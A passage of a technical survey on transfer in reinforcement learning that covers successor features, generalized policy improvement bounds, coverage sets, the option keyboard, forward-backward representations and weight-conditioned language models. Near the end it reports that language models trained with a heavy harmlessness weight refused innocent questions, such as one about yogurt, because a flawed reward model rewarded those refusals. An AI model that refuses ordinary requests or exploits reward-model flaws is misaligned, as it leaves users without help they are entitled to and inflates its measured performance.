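The second term is by far the most sensitive to a change in dynamics. The method can adjust a stored prediction to the new dynamics only for the next step, after which the prediction follows the old dynamics. A wrong next state can lose the agent a whole future's worth of reward, the same error can recur at every later step, and acting on the wrong values multiplies the loss again. Each of these three effects contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and feature and weight vectors of length 1, moving 0.1% of the probability to different next states can add as much as 0.4 through the first term and 3.6 through the second.

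Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021), in *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, had already proposed a bound for policies that move between environments. Its dynamics term includes only the change in next-state probabilities for the action being evaluated. The bound cannot be right as stated. Suppose the first action leads to the same junction in both environments, but the junction's left and right exits are swapped. The first action's dynamics are unchanged and the rewards are equal, so the bound is zero, yet the old policy takes the wrong exit. Nikulski and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the largest change over all states and actions.

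Their grid experiments also illustrate why bounds based on value errors tend to be pessimistic. Besides their full method, they tested one version trained under varied dynamics with a single step cost, and another trained under varied step costs with a single set of dynamics. The first had a larger average value error (0.263 against 0.186) but chose the best action in more states (91.3% against 86.8%). An error that shifts the values of all actions equally doesn't change which action is chosen, but it counts in full towards ε.

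### Deciding when stored policies are good enough

Nemecek and Parr obtain a much tighter bound by using the stored values themselves. They assume that the new weights are a sum of trained weights with no negative coefficients:

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …, with every α_i at least 0

The best policy for w can earn no more in each trained task than that task's own best policy. Its return under w is the sum of its returns in the trained tasks, each multiplied by that task's coefficient. Therefore, if V_i(s) is the best possible return in trained task i from state s, the best possible return under w is at most α₁V₁(s) + α₂V₂(s) + …. The agent gets a lower limit by evaluating its stored policies under w and taking the highest value.

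In the three-state example, the best returns from S in the two trained tasks are 1.09 and 1. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the upper limit is 0.5 × 1.09 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.045. The highest stored value under the new weights is 0.905, so no policy can beat the best stored one by more than 0.14 from S, whereas the distance bound allowed 14.1. The new bound is tighter because V_i(s) already reflects which rewards an agent can reach from s and how soon, so it doesn't need the factor 1/(1 − γ). Estimation errors widen the two limits, but they aren't multiplied by that factor either.

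The agent can use the upper and lower limits to decide when to train a new policy. It divides the gap between them by the lower limit and trains only if the result exceeds a threshold. Here the result is 0.14/0.905, about 15%, so an agent with a 10% threshold would train a policy it does not need, while one with a 20% threshold would not. As the collection grows, there may be many ways to write w as a sum of trained weights. A linear program, a standard optimization method, then finds the coefficients that give the lowest upper limit.

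Nemecek and Parr tested the rule on a grid with 12 objects. The agent started with 12 policies, each trained with rewards for one object and the goal, and then faced 1,573 tasks whose rewards were equal mixes of two to five of the original ones. With a threshold of 10%, it avoided learning a new policy about two thirds of the time. The distance bound overshot by much more than the whole gap between the upper and lower limits in this environment. In a second grid, where rewards depended on seven types of terrain, a threshold of just 1% reduced the number of stored policies by about a third.

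The rule can still lead to a lot of unnecessary training. On a simulated robotic arm with 12 targets, the original policies were already close to the best for most new tasks, so the lower limit hardly rose as policies were added. The upper limit changed much more. When the gap between the limits is wide, an agent cannot tell whether the best policy would perform near the upper limit or the lower one, so it has to train a policy to find out.

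These limits also apply only to the state where the agent evaluates them, which was the starting state in these experiments. The decision did not account for estimation error. That was harmless on the grids, where the values were practically exact, but it is less safe for the arm, where a neural network estimated the values.

### Limiting estimates for unfamiliar weights

The condition on the coefficients excludes many weightings. For example, with trained weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), it rules out any task that penalizes a feature the components learned to seek. *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) removed the condition. If a trained task has a negative coefficient, lower returns on that task raise the return on the new one. The upper limit therefore uses the lowest possible return on the trained task instead of the highest. When nothing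 better is available, the agent can use the lowest reward on any step, divided by 1 − γ, as a lower bound on that return.

For weights of (0.5, −0.5) in the three-state example, the limits are:

| Action in S | Lower limit | Upper limit | True best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| b | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The upper limit for a is 0.5 × 1.09 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.545, where 1.09 comes from the first task and 0 from the second, which has no negative rewards. This equals the lower limit, so the agent can compute the value of a exactly and determine that a is better than b, although it has never trained on a task with penalties. This precision depends on the lowest reward being zero. If some state had a reward of −1 in the second task, the lowest return could be −10, and the upper limit for a would rise to 5.545.

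Kim and colleagues use the limits to correct a network that estimates successor features for any reward weights. Such a network can be badly wrong far from its training data, for instance if it has learned to approach goals and the new weights reward staying away from them. They first describe training the network with a penalty for estimates outside the limits. Their main method, *constrained GPI*, leaves training unchanged and keeps the estimates within the limits when the agent acts. In the example, if the network gave b a value of 2, constrained GPI would lower it to 0, and the agent would correctly take a.

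The method outperformed ordinary GPI by large margins in all three test environments: a game of collecting objects, a simulated robotic arm, and a three-dimensional world seen through a first-person camera. It also did better on tasks that the earlier condition on the coefficients would have excluded. However, the limits depend on the stored values for the trained tasks. Errors in those values widen the limits, or make them wrong if the agent ignores the errors. Even when two estimates both lie within their limits, their order can be wrong, so the agent takes the worse action.

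## Choosing components that cover every weighting

The value floor and the distance bound both apply to performance under one new weighting. A developer who can choose which policies to train may want a guarantee for all weightings at once. This requires a collection of policies that covers every weighting and a way to tell when the collection is complete.

### The best return as a surface

From a fixed starting state, a policy's return under weights w is ψ·w. As the weights vary, this return traces a line with two features and a plane with three. Each policy has its own plane, and the best possible return under a given weighting is the height of the highest plane at that point. The highest parts of these planes form a convex surface made of flat pieces.

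A *coverage set* contains a policy for every flat piece, so for every weighting, at least one policy in the set is optimal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls this a convex coverage set. Infinitely many policies may each be optimal for some weighting, especially if policies can choose actions at random, but a coverage set needs only enough of them to cover every weighting.

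In the three-state example, there are three ways to act from S. Under weights of (w, 1 − w), they compare as follows:

| Behavior from S | ψ | Return | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take b (policy 2) | (0, 1) | 1 − w | w is below 0.16 |
| Take a, then cross to H | (1, 0.81) | 0.81 + 0.19w | w is between 0.16 and 0.90 |
| Take a, then stop (policy 1) | (1.09, 0) | 1.09w | w is above 0.90 |

The thresholds are the values of w where the lines cross. For example, 1 − w and 0.81 + 0.19w cross at w = 0.19/1.19, which is about 0.16.

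The agent has stored only policies 1 and 2, which do not form a coverage set. GPI over these two policies still produces all three behaviors, each at the right weightings. In S, action b has value 1 − w and action a has the larger of 1.09w and 0.81 + 0.19w, so the agent takes action a once w exceeds 0.16. In A, crossing has value 0.9(1 − w) and stopping has value 0.1w, so the agent crosses until w reaches 0.90 and stops above that. Policy 2 alone would have been enough, because its stored value for action a includes the crossing.

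*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves that GPI over a complete coverage set is optimal for every weighting. This follows from the GPI theorem, because for any weighting one of the stored policies is optimal and the recombined policy does at least as well. But with a complete set, the agent could follow the best stored policy from start to finish. GPI is more useful while the set is incomplete, as in the example.

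### Training at the corners

Training on many random weightings cannot establish that a set is complete, because a missing policy may be optimal only in a tiny part of weight space. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) remarked that it would be a nontrivial result to guarantee coverage with a finite number of ordinary single-reward training runs. The algorithm of Alegre and colleagues, SFOLS, does this by choosing each new training task on the basis of the policies found so far. It works as follows:

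1. Train one policy for each weighting that puts all the weight on a single feature.
2. Find the *corner weights*, where stored policies tie for best and the highest stored return changes slope.
3. At each corner, calculate an optimistic estimate of the best possible return. This is Nemecek and Parr's upper limit, based on the best returns in the tasks already solved. Its difference from the highest stored return is the possible improvement.
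4. Train a policy at the corner with the largest possible improvement. If its ψ is new, store it, discard the corners where it beats the stored policies, and find the new corners.
5. Repeat until no untested corners are left.

In the three-state example, the first step yields policies 1 and 2. Their lines cross at w = 0.478, where both earn 0.52. The best return is 1.09 in the first task and 1 in the second, so no policy can earn more than 1.04 at this corner, and the possible improvement is 0.52. Training there yields the route through H, which earns 0.90. Its line crosses the other two at w = 0.16 and w = 0.90, where the possible improvements are 0.13 and 0.07. The algorithm trains at both of these corners, finds no new policy, and stops, having solved five tasks and found all three policies.

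Within a region where one stored policy is the best of the collection, the highest stored return is linear in the weights. The best possible return is convex, so the gap between the two is also convex and is largest at a corner of the region. Checking the corners is therefore enough, because if the gap is zero at every corner, it is zero everywhere. The number of training tasks is at most proportional to the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of corners.

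A developer can also stop early, once no corner has a possible improvement above a chosen tolerance. The stored policies then fall short of the best return by at most that tolerance under any weighting, and GPI can only reduce the shortfall. In the example, a tolerance of 0.15 would have stopped the algorithm after three tasks. SFOLS uses the upper limit to choose the next training task, whereas Nemecek and Parr took tasks in the order they arrived.

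Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS in Deep Sea Treasure, a 10-by-11 grid where a submarine looks for treasure and loses reward for every step. There are ten treasures, and the coverage set has one policy for each. After three training tasks, GPI was optimal for every weighting, so the submarine could reach seven treasures that no stored policy had gone to. The stored policies alone became a coverage set only at the thirteenth task. SFOLS checks the stored policies, not the policy that GPI builds from them, so it kept training long after further training had stopped changing the submarine's behavior.

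A comparison with worst-case policy iteration shows why the developer's choice of guarantee matters. This method always trains on the weighting where the stored policies earn least, and stops when that minimum no longer rises. Suppose it has stored policy 2 and the route through H in the three-state example. The lowest return is then 0.84, at w = 0.16, and adding another policy can't raise it, so the method stops without finding policy 1. In the experiments, it also stopped with an incomplete set in all three environments, although it was ahead for the first five tasks in one of them, a grid with four rooms. On a simulated robotic arm with four targets, SFOLS solved the problem after five tasks, while the other methods had not matched it after fifteen.

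### Corners compared with balls

Covering weight space with balls, as Barreto and colleagues proposed, took 142 policies in the three-state example, compared with three for a coverage set. The number of balls also grows quickly with the number of features, because each feature adds a dimension that the balls have to fill. For the same discount factor, feature length and tolerated shortfall of 0.1, a comparison of volumes gives a minimum of about 11,000 policies with three features and 640,000 with four.

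*Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (Parr, 2013) describes the same contrast for an agent that stores policies for one room without knowing how valuable it will be to leave through each exit. These exit values correspond to the weights. A grid over all possible exit values needs ((V_max − V_min)/ε)^d policies, where d is the number of states just outside the exits, V_max and V_min are the limits on their values, and ε is the grid spacing. If the values range over 10 units and the spacing is 0.1, the grid needs 100 policies for one exit and 100 million for four. Parr's alternative also uses the convex surface. A set of linear programs finds the exit values for which the stored policies are worst, and the agent trains a new policy for those values.

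Balls are wasteful because they are placed without regard to where the best policy changes. A coverage set needs only one policy for each flat piece, however large the piece is, but the number of policies still often grows exponentially with the number of features, and so does the number of corners. Even two features can produce many corners. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) constructs problems with n states and two objectives, each the probability of reaching a target, in which the trade-off curve has at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c, which grows faster than any power of n. An exact coverage set is then impractical to compute for large n, although allowing a tolerance may make the task manageable.

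### Weights that change from state to state

GPI uses the new task's weights in every state. The *option keyboard* lets the agent use different weights in different states, so a small collection of policies can produce many more behaviors. In the three-state example, GPI with only policy 1 takes b and earns 0.6 under weights of (0.4, 0.6). If the agent instead uses weights of (1, 0) in S, it takes a. It can then switch back to the task's weights in A and cross, for a return of 0.886, the best possible. With suitable weights in each state, policy 1 alone can produce all three behaviors.

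*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) compares the stored policies to piano keys and the weightings to chords. A second learner, the player, looks at the current state and chooses a chord. GPI then selects actions with those weights until it selects a special action that ends the chord, and the player chooses again. The player learns from the actual reward, so the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the features, but the player has to practice on the task first.

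The first experiment was a foraging game in which an agent had to keep its levels of two nutrients within certain limits. At any moment, each nutrient could be desirable, undesirable or irrelevant. Covering every combination for m nutrients would take 3^m separate skills, or 59,049 for ten nutrients. The keyboard needs only one trained skill per nutrient. In the experiment, two trained skills gave the player eight chords, and the player did well in two versions of the game with different limits. Without chords, the usefulness of the same two skills varied greatly between the versions.

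In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and then had to reach a target that kept moving. Players that could choose among four, six or eight directions learned faster than one that controlled the joints directly, and did better than one limited to the three trained directions. Players with more directions to choose from learned more slowly but performed better in the end.

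A keyboard that uses the task's own weights in every state is identical to GPI, so the best possible player does at least as well as GPI. A trained player may do worse, so the value floor depends on how well the player has learned. For instance, under weights of (0.5, 0.5), a player that chooses (0, 1) in S takes b and earns 0.5, while policy 1 earns 0.545.

### A smaller set for the keyboard

The original work left open which policies to store. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds a set of policies sufficient for all weightings. Its player is a network that receives the task's weights as well as the state, so it can respond to a new weighting without further training.

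The algorithm begins with one policy, such as one trained on equal weights, and trains the player on the corner weights. It then checks at each corner whether the agent could do better by taking some other action once and following the player afterwards. If so, and if the player has learned everything it can, no chord produces that action from the stored policies. The algorithm trains a new policy for one of the corners where this happens, removes any redundant policies, and trains the player again. It stops when it finds no better action at any corner. Unlike SFOLS, it checks what the agent can do by recombining its policies, so it doesn't keep adding policies that recombination has made unnecessary.

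Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished keyboard is optimal for every weighting and stores no more policies than the coverage set contains. It can need just as many. For example, if the environment consists of separate corridors and a different corridor is best under each weighting, a policy for walking down one corridor doesn't help with another, so the keyboard must store all the policies in the coverage set.

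The experiments compared the keyboard method with SFOLS, averaging results over 15 training runs. Both methods had the same number of environment interactions per stored policy, from 25,000 to 100,000 depending on the environment, but the keyboard used half of its interactions to train the player. In Minecart, where a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, the keyboard was close to optimal with only two or three stored policies. It also outperformed SFOLS in a highway driving simulation with three features. In a robotic arm environment, the arm moved a block towards 2, 4, 6 or 8 possible targets, with one feature for each target. The keyboard's advantage over SFOLS increased with the number of targets, which fits the theory, since coverage sets tend to grow quickly with the number of features.

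The choice of training weightings mattered less consistently. A version of the method that picked them at random also did well in Minecart but did worse on the highway. With the robotic arm, its disadvantage shrank as the number of targets grew. With more features, the agent has more ways to combine its policies and can probably make up for a less suitable set.

### Conditions on the guarantee

Both algorithms are guaranteed to be optimal only if every training run finds an optimal policy for its weights. The keyboard also needs a player that learns the best chords whenever suitable ones exist. If every policy trained by SFOLS is within ε of the best return for its task, the final set is within ε for every weighting, but a developer who trains neural networks usually doesn't know ε. In the keyboard experiments, the player's training was limited to five rounds of corner weights per stored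 policy, and the search for better actions covered only a random sample of recorded experience. The proof doesn't allow for either shortcut. The results are evidence that the method works well in practice, but they don't establish that any of the trained keyboards covered every weighting.

Both papers also restrict "every weighting" to weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. Their reason is that multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, which is true, but doing so can't make a negative weight positive. If there are two features, a policy that avoids both is useless when both weights are positive, so a coverage set may leave it out, yet it may be the best policy when both are negative. A developer can reverse the sign of a feature that is always undesirable, such as fuel use, but has to know before training that it is undesirable. The sets also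 cover only the starting states used in training, so an agent that starts somewhere else may lack a suitable policy.

Preferences that aren't weighted sums can require policies that a coverage set doesn't have to include. Suppose the three-state example had a fourth policy with ψ = (0.5, 0.85). This policy isn't the best for any nonnegative weights. But it is the best of the four for someone who needs at least 0.84 of the second feature in every run and otherwise wants as much as possible of the first.

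The keyboard can handle some rewards that no fixed weighting can express. In a game with two types of items, for example, the agent had to collect all the items of one type before any of the other. A player using the stored policies learned to do this, while an agent that learned from scratch failed. Alegre and colleagues prove that the keyboard can represent the best policy if, in every state, that policy takes an action that an optimal policy for some weighting would also take. They also show that a complete coverage set is not always enough. In their counterexample, the features of the best action lie between those of three other actions, so no chord ranks it first.

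All of these results take the list of features as given. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that features chosen in advance may miss important aspects of the environment, and even a complete coverage set does not make up for that.

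## Training one policy that takes the weights as input

A library of separate policies has to grow whenever a new weighting requires different behavior. The alternative is to train one network on many weightings, with the weights w as an input, and give it the new w when the task changes. Schaul and colleagues proposed this design in 2015 as the *universal value function*. The network estimates the best possible action-values, Q*(s, a, w), for any weights, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. For weights outside the training set, the estimates depend on how the network interpolates between the values it learned.

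### Why interpolation has no value floor

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent has two actions in the starting state. "Grab" yields features (0.95, 0.5) and ends the episode. "Walk" yields nothing and leads to a junction, where one exit yields (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). A network has learned the exact best values for weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and interpolates linearly between them:

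| Action | Best value, weights (1, 0) | Best value, weights (0, 1) | Interpolated value, (0.5, 0.5) | True best value, (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Walk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The agent walks and earns 0.45. It would have earned 0.725 by grabbing, as the best policy for the training task (1, 0) does. So the agent does worse than that policy, even though the network makes no error at either trained weighting.

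To earn 0.9, the agent would have to take both exits. The interpolated value equals Nemecek and Parr's upper limit, which no policy is guaranteed to reach. GPI avoids this mistake because every value it compares is one the agent could earn by following an actual policy. The proof of the value floor requires that a Bellman backup never lower an entry in the table, but here one backup lowers 0.9 to 0.45.

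Real networks don't have to interpolate linearly, so their estimates can be too high or too low. Since all weightings share the same network parameters, the estimates may also be wrong at the reward weights used in training.

### Universal successor features

In a universal value function, w specifies both the task and the policy. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, separated the two. Their network takes the state and a vector z, and estimates the successor features ψ(s, a, z) of the policy that is best for weights z. The agent then multiplies by the weights of the actual task:

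Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

In the example, the successor features of walking are (0.9, 0) under the first policy and (0, 0.9) under the second. Their average is (0.45, 0.45), which is worth 0.45 under the new weights, so the agent correctly chooses to grab. An average of two policies' successor features is what an agent would expect to collect if it tossed a coin at the start to pick which policy to follow, so it doesn't imply that the agent can reach both exits at once.

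Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent picks a training weighting w, acts under it, and records each state, action, feature vector and next state.
2. It samples several vectors z, for example from a normal distribution centered on w.
3. For each z, it finds the action a′ with the highest ψ(s′, a′, z)·z in the next state, and moves ψ(s, a, z) towards φ + γψ(s′, a′, z).

The third step doesn't use w, which only affects what experience the agent gathers. The network can therefore learn policies for weights the agent has never acted under. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes a variant that learns from a fixed data set and corrects only the total ψ·z, not each entry of ψ. That is enough for acting under z, but errors in the entries can cancel under z and reappear when the agent evaluates the same policy under other weights.

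For a new task with weights w, the agent can query the network only at z = w, which amounts to using a universal value function with the weighted sum built in. It can also choose a set of candidates z, such as the training weightings or random samples, and apply GPI to their policies. This restores the guarantee that the resulting policy has at least the value of each candidate policy, minus the usual 2ε/(1 − γ).

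The distance bound becomes

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · min_z ‖w − z‖ + ‖w‖ · max_z δ(z))

where δ(z) is the largest error in the estimated successor features of candidate z. If the only candidate is w itself, the first term disappears, because the network supposedly contains the best policy for exactly these weights. But the second term now depends on δ(w), the error at a point where the network may never have trained. The bound is still correct, but a developer can't calculate it without knowing how well the network generalizes.

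Borsa and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a traveler who wants coffee and food. One place has perfect coffee and no food, and another has perfect food and no coffee. By searching, which carries a small penalty, the traveler can also reach five places that offer a mixture. The training weightings were (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which searching is never worthwhile. GPI over these two policies never searches either, because both policies would go to one of the first two places after a search, so searching would only add the penalty. When both weights are 0.707, each of those two places is worth 0.707, while the best mixed place is worth 1 minus the search penalty. The universal network, trained on z sampled from the whole range, quickly came close to the best return on about 50 test weightings.

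The order was different in a larger test, where an agent moved through a three-dimensional room with four types of objects. It trained on four weightings, each rewarding a single type, and was then tested without further learning on new weightings, some of which penalized objects. GPI over the four training policies did better than querying the network at the new weights. Adding the policy for the new weights to the four candidates sometimes made the agent perform worse, especially with penalties, and Borsa and colleagues considered estimation error a very likely cause. When they sampled z from a wider region during training, the direct query improved and almost matched GPI.

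### One representation for every reward

Universal successor features still need a list of reward features. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removes this requirement by using visit counts, as Dayan's successor representation does, but for state-action pairs instead of states alone. Let M^π(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected discounted number of times an agent takes action a′ in state s′, after taking action a in state s and then following π.

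A *forward-backward representation* consists of two networks that output vectors of length d. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a vector z that specifies a policy. The backward network B takes only a state and an action. Together they must satisfy two conditions:

π_z(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z)·z

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

Here ρ is the share of the training data in which the agent takes a′ in s′. Training requires only observed transitions and random vectors z, not rewards. For a new reward r, the agent computes z_r, the average of r(s, a)B(s, a) over the training data, and follows π_{z_r}.

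If both conditions hold exactly, this policy is optimal for every bounded reward. The proof is short:

1. Multiplying the factorized visits by the rewards and summing gives the value of any policy π_z as F(s, a, z)·z_r.
2. For z = z_r, this value is F(s, a, z_r)·z_r.
3. By definition, π_{z_r} takes the action that maximizes this same quantity. It is therefore greedy with respect to its own values, which makes it optimal.

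The vector z_r is an average of rewards times fixed vectors, so it is linear in the reward. If r = w·φ, then z_r is the sum of the features' vectors, weighted by w. A new weighting therefore requires only a new weighted sum of stored vectors, but the resulting policy and its values are not weighted sums of the old ones. In the experiments, adding the vectors for two goals gave a policy that went to the nearer one, and subtracting the vectors for forbidden places made the agent avoid them.

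Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robotic arm, and in the game Ms. Pac-Man with 148 possible target positions. Performance rose with the vector length d, and the best version roughly matched methods trained specifically for reaching goals. With d = 25 in a four-room maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal because the short vectors didn't clearly distinguish nearby positions.

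### What an inexact factorization costs

Suppose that for the policy π_{z_r}, the product F·B differs from the true visits divided by ρ by at most ε on average over the training data, whatever the starting state and action. Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy then falls short of the best return by at most

3ε · max|r| / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 30ε. Returns lie between −10 and 10, so the bound is useless once ε reaches 0.67, which is about 7% of the total expected visits of 10. Training reduces the error averaged over many random z, so the error may still be large for the particular z_r a developer needs.

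An exact representation also requires long vectors. Touati and Ollivier showed that one exists if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that no smaller d is enough. A grid with 100 squares and four actions needs vectors of length 400, and a continuous world needs infinitely long ones. With a smaller d, the errors in the best action-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, if a reward is uncorrelated with every entry of B, its z_r is zero, so the agent estimates every action's value as zero, no matter how much the developer scales up the reward.

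These are worst cases, and a developer may not care about most possible rewards. Touati and Ollivier found that d = 2 per dimension of the grid is enough to reach any single square on a grid that wraps around at its edges. The optimality theorem covers every reward, but the versions people can train are useful only for some.

Another problem is that F has to predict the visits of a policy that itself depends on F. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach found that this circular dependence breaks the usual proof of convergence. Their *one-step* version predicts visits under the fixed policy that collected the data, then acts greedily for the new reward. Its errors were 100,000 times smaller in small test problems, and it performed 24% better on average across ten simulated control domains.

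The one-step version is not guaranteed to be optimal, but the GPI theorem applies with the data-collecting policy as the single component. With exact values, the one-step version therefore earns at least as much as that policy under any reward. Full forward-backward representations can get a similar lower bound. Touati and Ollivier suggest taking the highest value of F(s, a, z)·z_r over a set of z close to the training distribution, which is GPI over the policies for those z. They did not need this fallback in their experiments.

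### When the data are limited

Methods of this kind often learn from a fixed data set. The training update then evaluates F at the action the current policy would take next, and if that action is missing from the data, nothing corrects an overestimate. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found clear evidence of such errors on a simulated walking robot. Many of the learned visit counts were negative, which is impossible, and others were enormous.

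BREEZE learns values only from actions in the data and penalizes the policy for departing from the behavior that produced the data. Its policy has the same form as the post-training solution for language models, with the data-collecting policy in place of the reference model. BREEZE also uses more expressive networks. On one data set for the walking robot, BREEZE scored 693 and the ordinary forward-backward method scored 661. With only 100,000 transitions, BREEZE scored 525 and the forward-backward method scored 264.

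On another data set with 100,000 transitions, BREEZE scored lower than the ordinary method for a four-legged robot, 181 against 198. The full-data scores are also the best from any point in training, which a developer couldn't pick without knowing the test tasks. Still, the comparison suggests that a lack of data can lower scores far more than the choice between two methods on a large data set.

### Which tasks the designer expects

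A vector z of limited length describes some different rewards identically, so they all get the same policy. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that the policy with the best average return across those rewards is the optimal policy for their mean, weighted by how likely each reward is.

Suppose the network can't distinguish a task that gives a reward of 1 for entering a room from one that gives −5. If the first is nine times as likely, the mean reward for entering is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the best policy on average enters the room in both tasks. In the second task, the agent then gets −5, when staying outside would have given 0. Ollivier notes that the best policy doesn't hedge against this uncertainty, since the objective is only the average return.

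The usual method with successor features is to fit weights to the new reward and act optimally for the fitted reward. Ollivier shows that this is best on average if the reward in every state is independent random noise. It generally isn't best under other assumptions, such as when each task rewards reaching one random place. Training a network to directly output the best values for each reward also requires some assumption of this kind because, as Di Ventura and colleagues point out, the network needs a set of rewards to train on.

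### Objectives that are not linear in visits

Even an exact forward-backward representation covers only objectives that add up rewards over visits. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give an example with one state and two actions. If the goal is to use both actions equally often, the best policy chooses each with probability one half. The ordinary method always takes the highest-valued action, so it may learn only the two policies that repeat a single action.

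Their *soft* version rewards randomness during training, and the amount of randomness varies with z. They prove that, with an exact representation, for any differentiable function of the visits, some z comes arbitrarily close to the best result. The theorem gives no formula for that z, so the agent has to search for it. In practice, the agent sampled 1,024 vectors, estimated the visits each would lead to, and kept the best.

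In a small environment with one real decision, the ordinary method averaged 0.54 over seven kinds of objective and the soft version averaged 0.63. Adding a separate generative model to estimate visits raised the ordinary method to 0.68 and the soft version to 0.89. With that model, both methods scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards, but on exploration the soft version scored 0.90 and the ordinary one 0.37. On tasks with a constraint, the soft version scored 0.65 and the ordinary one 0, but the soft version's margin of error was ±0.52 over three training runs, so the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

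### Language models that accept weights

A developer can write the weights into a language model's prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) start each prompt with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Separate reward models score the response on each objective, and reinforcement learning trains the language model on the weighted sum of these scores. After training, a user can change the weights by changing the phrase.

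The developer still has to choose which weightings to sample in training. Lee and colleagues found that no fixed choice worked well in every case. Sampling mostly near equal weights was sufficient for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, a model trained that way behaved almost the same at every weighting, and sampling near the extremes worked better.

Training to maximize average return can also lower the return on rare weightings. Suppose 10% of sampled weightings are difficult, and a change to the model lowers their return by 0.5 while raising the return on all the others by 0.5. The average rises by 0.4, so training favors the change even though it leaves the worst-served users worse off.

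MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, therefore changes the sampling distribution during training. It starts with all weightings equally likely. In each round, it samples some weightings, scores the model's responses, and shifts the distribution towards weightings with low scores. It then trains the model on weightings from the new distribution. It also limits how concentrated the distribution can become, so that training doesn't settle on a single weighting.

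However, a low return doesn't always mean that the model could do better. An adversary that searches for low returns can, like worst-case policy iteration, get stuck on a weighting where even the best policy earns little and neglect others where the model could still improve.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and tested it at 11 weightings for each pair of objectives. They compared MAESTRO with Panacea, which feeds the weights into added layers, and Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores into the prompt. Two other methods, Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups, average the parameters of separately trained models. The table gives the weighted score at whichever weighting each method served worst, averaged over five runs:

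| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Concise and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |

MAESTRO was clearly ahead on the two conversational tasks but not on summaries, where the two objectives hardly conflict and there is little for an adversary to find. The table doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the methods differ in many ways besides how they choose weightings. In a direct comparison with three fixed distributions, which does isolate that effect, the adversary improved results modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness and much more for humor and helpfulness.

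Training the single model took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 102 for 11 separate models, one per weighting. Lee and colleagues report that the single model matched or exceeded the separate ones. This is encouraging, but any separate model that it beat can't have been optimal for its weighting, so matching the separate models doesn't establish that the single model is close to the best possible return.

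High scores also depended on flaws in the reward models. On one data set, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different harmlessness model penalized them.

Lee and colleagues prove that if a model is within ε of the best return at every weighting, it is also within ε of the best achievable worst case. But this assumes good performance at every weighting, and testing 11 of them gives only a lower bound on ε, equal to the largest gap found. When the model generates text, it samples tokens according to the prompt, without comparing their values under any other policy. Nothing in the method prevents it from scoring below a model trained for a nearby weighting, so it has no guaranteed minimum value.

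## Applying the best-component rule to language models

A language model picks one token at a time, so generalized policy improvement (GPI) can in principle apply to it directly. At each *prefix* (the prompt plus the text so far), the recombined policy appends the token with the highest value under any component. A token's value under a component is the average reward of the finished response if that component writes everything after the token.

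A model that only writes text meets two premises of the value floor almost perfectly: the dynamics don't change, and there is a single decision maker. The third premise, that the values under the new reward are accurate, is very hard to meet.

### Text, tools and users

Appending a token is a fixed, known step, so the dynamics can't drift the way a robot's surroundings can. One program compares the values and appends the token, so there are no other agents whose choices could make the values out of date. The components need a common vocabulary to have the same actions.

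This changes when the model uses tools or talks to people, because other sources then write part of the text. The theorem allows random transitions, such as unpredictable search results, but their probabilities must be the same as when the developer estimated the values. Suppose a clarifying question leads to a reward of 1 if the user answers it and 0 if not. If 90% of users answered in testing, the stored value of asking is 0.9. If only half of the new users answer, the true value is 0.5. A recombined policy that relies on the stored value will still ask, even when another component could have earned 0.7 by answering directly.

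The prefix also has to contain everything relevant that has happened. If a system drops old messages to save space, two different conversations can end up with the same prefix, and the single value stored for it can't be right for both.

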